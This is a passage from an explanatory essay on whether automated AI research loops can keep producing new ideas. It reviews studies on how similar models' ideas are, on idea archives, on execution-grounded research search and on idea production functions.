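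The draws weren't independent either, since the model could see the earlier titles, which should have reduced repetition. If most of the repeats were real, the model was even more repetitive than the formula implies.

Studies that use measures other than duplicate counts have mixed results. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) took 200 product ideas from people and measured how far each was from the nearest AI idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 AI ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. But the human idea that was hardest to match got only slightly closer. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared models' research ideas with 11,683 human ones and found that every model's mix of idea types was far from the human mix.

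### Do all models have the same ideas?

Using several models may not enlarge a loop's pool of ideas much, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, with 50 answers to each request. The average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

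These similarities look high because Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity between models could therefore come from answering the same question in the same style. That doesn't explain all of it, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Neither study measured how similar people's answers are, and people also repeat ideas, such as the comparison of time to a river, which dates back to ancient Greece.

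Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models. About 80% compared time to a river, but 36 other comparisons appeared at least once. Like the uneven pool, this set has a few very common ideas and many rare ones. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once, so asking for a list may be a good way to reach the rarer ideas.

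Asking for originality helped less. With the best wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

### Fresh starts from the same place

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that people's first ideas differ widely, while a model's first ideas come from a shared central region. Over the next few ideas, people and models branched out at almost the same rate. A research loop that restarts with an empty archive will therefore tend to return to the same region. Giving each copy of the model an ordinary persona spread out the first ideas more than giving it a "creative" one.

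Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, measured how much a record of earlier ideas helps. They extracted 273 recurring building blocks, such as techniques and evaluation methods, from 16,068 papers on language models, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose 300 promising combinations of three blocks.

| How the 300 combinations were chosen | Effective number of different ideas |
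|---|---|
| Claude, in 300 separate calls | 56.5 |
| Claude, in one session | 197.9 |
| Gemini, in 300 separate calls | 97.4 |
| Gemini, in one session | 182.7 |
| At random | 250.4 |

This count treats combinations that share building blocks as partly the same. Claude's output was more than three times as varied when it could see its earlier choices. The model in the 2024 study could see its earlier titles too and still repeated itself, but it had to come up with thousands of ideas without a menu of building blocks. The count also doesn't measure quality, and nobody rated the ideas from the single sessions separately.

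Variety can disappear again once the research starts. Artiles and colleagues put ten of Claude's separately generated ideas through an automated research pipeline. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, was the subject of two of the ideas but eight of the finished reports. For Gemini, the number rose from four to five. These samples are small, but they suggest that a loop needs to check its results for variety, as well as its proposals.

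### What happens when the ideas face a test

Having many different ideas is of little use if none of them work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built software that turns a model's ideas into code, runs hundreds of experiments in parallel and returns the scores. One task was to speed up the training of a small language model, and the other was to improve how a model learns mathematics by trial and error. In each round after the first, the model received some requests for variations on successful ideas and others for something completely different.

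Within ten rounds, this search cut the training time on the first task from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes and raised accuracy on the second from 48.0% to 69.4%. In a three-round test with GPT-5, it also clearly outperformed generating the same number of ideas without feedback. Passing results from one round to the next therefore seems to have helped, although the comparison covers only one task.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon levelled off, while Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving. The training task still had room for improvement, since people had got the time down to 2.1 minutes. On the mathematics task, the search narrowly beat the best student in a Stanford course, who reached 68.8%.

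Si and colleagues then tried to train a model to produce better ideas, using each idea's test result as the reward. The average reward rose, but the highest reward didn't. The share of ideas for the training task that were one of two simple changes rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 of 128 by the end.

The reward explains much of this. It was 1 divided by the trained model's error. The original program scored about 0.307, and the best one the search found scored about 0.318. An idea whose code crashed scored zero. If a bold idea reached 0.318 but crashed half the time, its average would be 0.159, so the training would favour a harmless change that always ran. This method rewards a good average, although science benefits more from an occasional breakthrough.

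In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) used the same mathematics task to test Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist. The best run raised accuracy from 47.8% to 68.0% on questions not used in the search. The agents did this mainly by combining techniques from recent papers and tuning the settings. This is useful engineering, and a human researcher might well do the same, but it relies on ideas already in the literature and adds little to them.

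Their agents did better on a system that stores each part of a long document as a small set of extra weights. They tried redesigning the network, adding training objectives and changing how the sets were merged, but accuracy at finding a fact stayed at or below 51.7%. They then made the merging depend on the question, and accuracy rose to 90.8%. Changing how they divided and cleaned the document raised it to 98.0%. Here an agent got past several failed ideas and identified the real problem, although only on an artificial test.

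### Other people's ideas

AI-generated ideas can differ from one another and still copy earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written proposals and papers. The experts found that 18 of the 50 (36%) copied an existing method or borrowed a large part of one without credit. The source papers' authors confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of the 50), including three of the ten papers by The AI Scientist.

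The proposals had already passed an automated novelty check, which rejected only about 1% of what it screened. They overlapped in their methods, not their wording.

Experts who search for copying will find some in human work too, so these figures don't show that models copy more than people do. But copying still reduces the number of new ideas. If the same shares applied to a pool of 200 ideas, 48 to 72 would already be in the literature. An archive that compares new ideas only with its own contents would count all of those as new.

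### Harder to find, or finished?

New ideas can get harder to find without running out. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that human research effort has risen substantially while productivity per researcher has fallen sharply. By the time of the study, achieving the regular doubling of computer chip density known as Moore's Law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

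Economists describe this kind of process with an idea production function:

new ideas per year = θ L^λ A^φ.

A is the stock of existing ideas, L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much adding researchers helps. If it's 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if it's lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ shows how the existing stock affects the search. If it's positive, old ideas make new ones easier to find. If it's negative, the easy ideas have already been found and each new one takes more work.

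Dividing by A gives the growth rate of the stock:

θ L^λ A^(φ − 1).

When research effort is constant, the growth rate of the stock of ideas depends on φ. If φ is exactly 1, the stock grows by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero as the stock gets larger, but the stock never stops growing. With φ at 0, for example, researchers find the same number of new ideas every year. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises.

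Moore's Law allows a rough estimate of φ. Twenty doublings multiply a chip's density by about a million. If keeping those doublings at a steady pace took 18 times as many researchers, and λ is 1, then φ is about 0.8. Earlier ideas still help, but each doubling needs about 16% more researchers than the last.

Whether this means that ideas are "harder to find" depends on whether one counts percentage or absolute growth. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why that should be the benchmark. In absolute terms, each researcher at the end of those twenty doublings added over 50,000 times as much density as one at the beginning.

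A loop that runs one model on a fixed budget applies constant effort. Its progress will keep slowing if its φ is below 1, and will stop if it has a closed pool of 200 ideas. Nobody has measured φ for a research loop, and a curve of the loop's best scores isn't enough to determine it, because the scores may have a ceiling unrelated to the supply of ideas.

Lange and colleagues' experiment provides a little evidence about λ. Two workers matched one worker's best result in less than half the time, but four did no better than two. Copies of one model probably duplicate one another's work more than human researchers do.

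Human researchers may be starting to converge as well. Qianyue Hao and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026) that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. If so, the literature that loops depend on for new ideas could become less varied.

### Adding to the pool

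Using several models probably helps more than the Hivemind results suggest. When Claude and Gemini chose combinations in separate calls, only about 5% of the combinations appeared in both sets, although both models favoured interpretability. A second model can therefore add many specific ideas, but it may not add new subjects.

Another option is to keep an archive that rewards ideas for being different, as MAP-Elites does. In a test on financial research, *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) found that runs whose ideas differed more within each round tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.43 across 28 runs. But the two GPT models produced more varied ideas than the other two, and the correlation may only reflect that they were better at the task.

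Artiles and colleagues looked for combinations that researchers were unlikely to think of. They trained one small model to learn which building blocks fit together, and another to learn which combinations suited existing groups of authors. Choosing combinations that scored well on the first model and badly on the second gave 225.2 effectively different ideas, more than either language model produced. Ten human raters scored a small sample of these ideas as highly as Claude's ideas.

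They also trained the two models only on papers from before 2025 and tried to predict the combinations that would appear that year. The top 10,000 guesses, less than 1% of the possibilities, contained up to 31% of the combinations in the 2025 papers. Most of these were building blocks that authors had already used together. The best setting found 40 of the 1,411 completely new combinations, about three times as many as expected by chance, which suggests a real but modest ability to find ideas outside the usual range.

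Training doesn't have to make a model repetitive. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a small model to produce more original proposals, and its score for covering different research approaches rose from 0.738 to 0.943. The contrast with Si and colleagues' result suggests that the choice of reward strongly affects how varied a model's ideas are, although these proposals were not tested.

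Experiments could add the most, because they can produce facts that weren't in the model or the literature. The 273 building blocks allow about 3.35 million combinations of three, and a single new block would add another 37,128. Most of those combinations would be worthless, but the calculation shows how a growing archive could keep providing new ideas. For that to happen, the agents would have to discover something that works as a new building block, rather than just combine old techniques more skilfully.

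### When the new ideas come from a new model

The simplest remedy is to wait for a better model. Opus 4.5 kept finding improvements after two of its contemporaries had levelled off. In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol still generated about 15 hypotheses in the sixth round, compared with 6 from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Lange and colleagues found that the choice of model affected their papers' review scores more than the software around it did.

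It's less clear that this progress belongs to the loop. Suppose a loop starts with an empty archive and scores 50 on some task. A year later, it has a full archive and a new model, and it scores 75. Running the two missing combinations would show where the gain came from. The results might look like this:

| | Empty archive | Full archive |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 60 |
| New model | 70 | 75 |

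The archive adds 10 points to the old model's score but only 5 to the new one's, perhaps because it repeats some information already in the new model. Switching to the new model without any archive would have gained 20 of the 25 points.

If the new model learned from the loop's results, finding the loop's share of those 20 points would require training a second model in the same way but without those results. That would be very expensive for a large model.

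This matters a lot for predicting whether loops can sustain progress by themselves, though someone who just wants the best result can ignore it. A loop that relies on a better model every year will slow down if the models stop improving.
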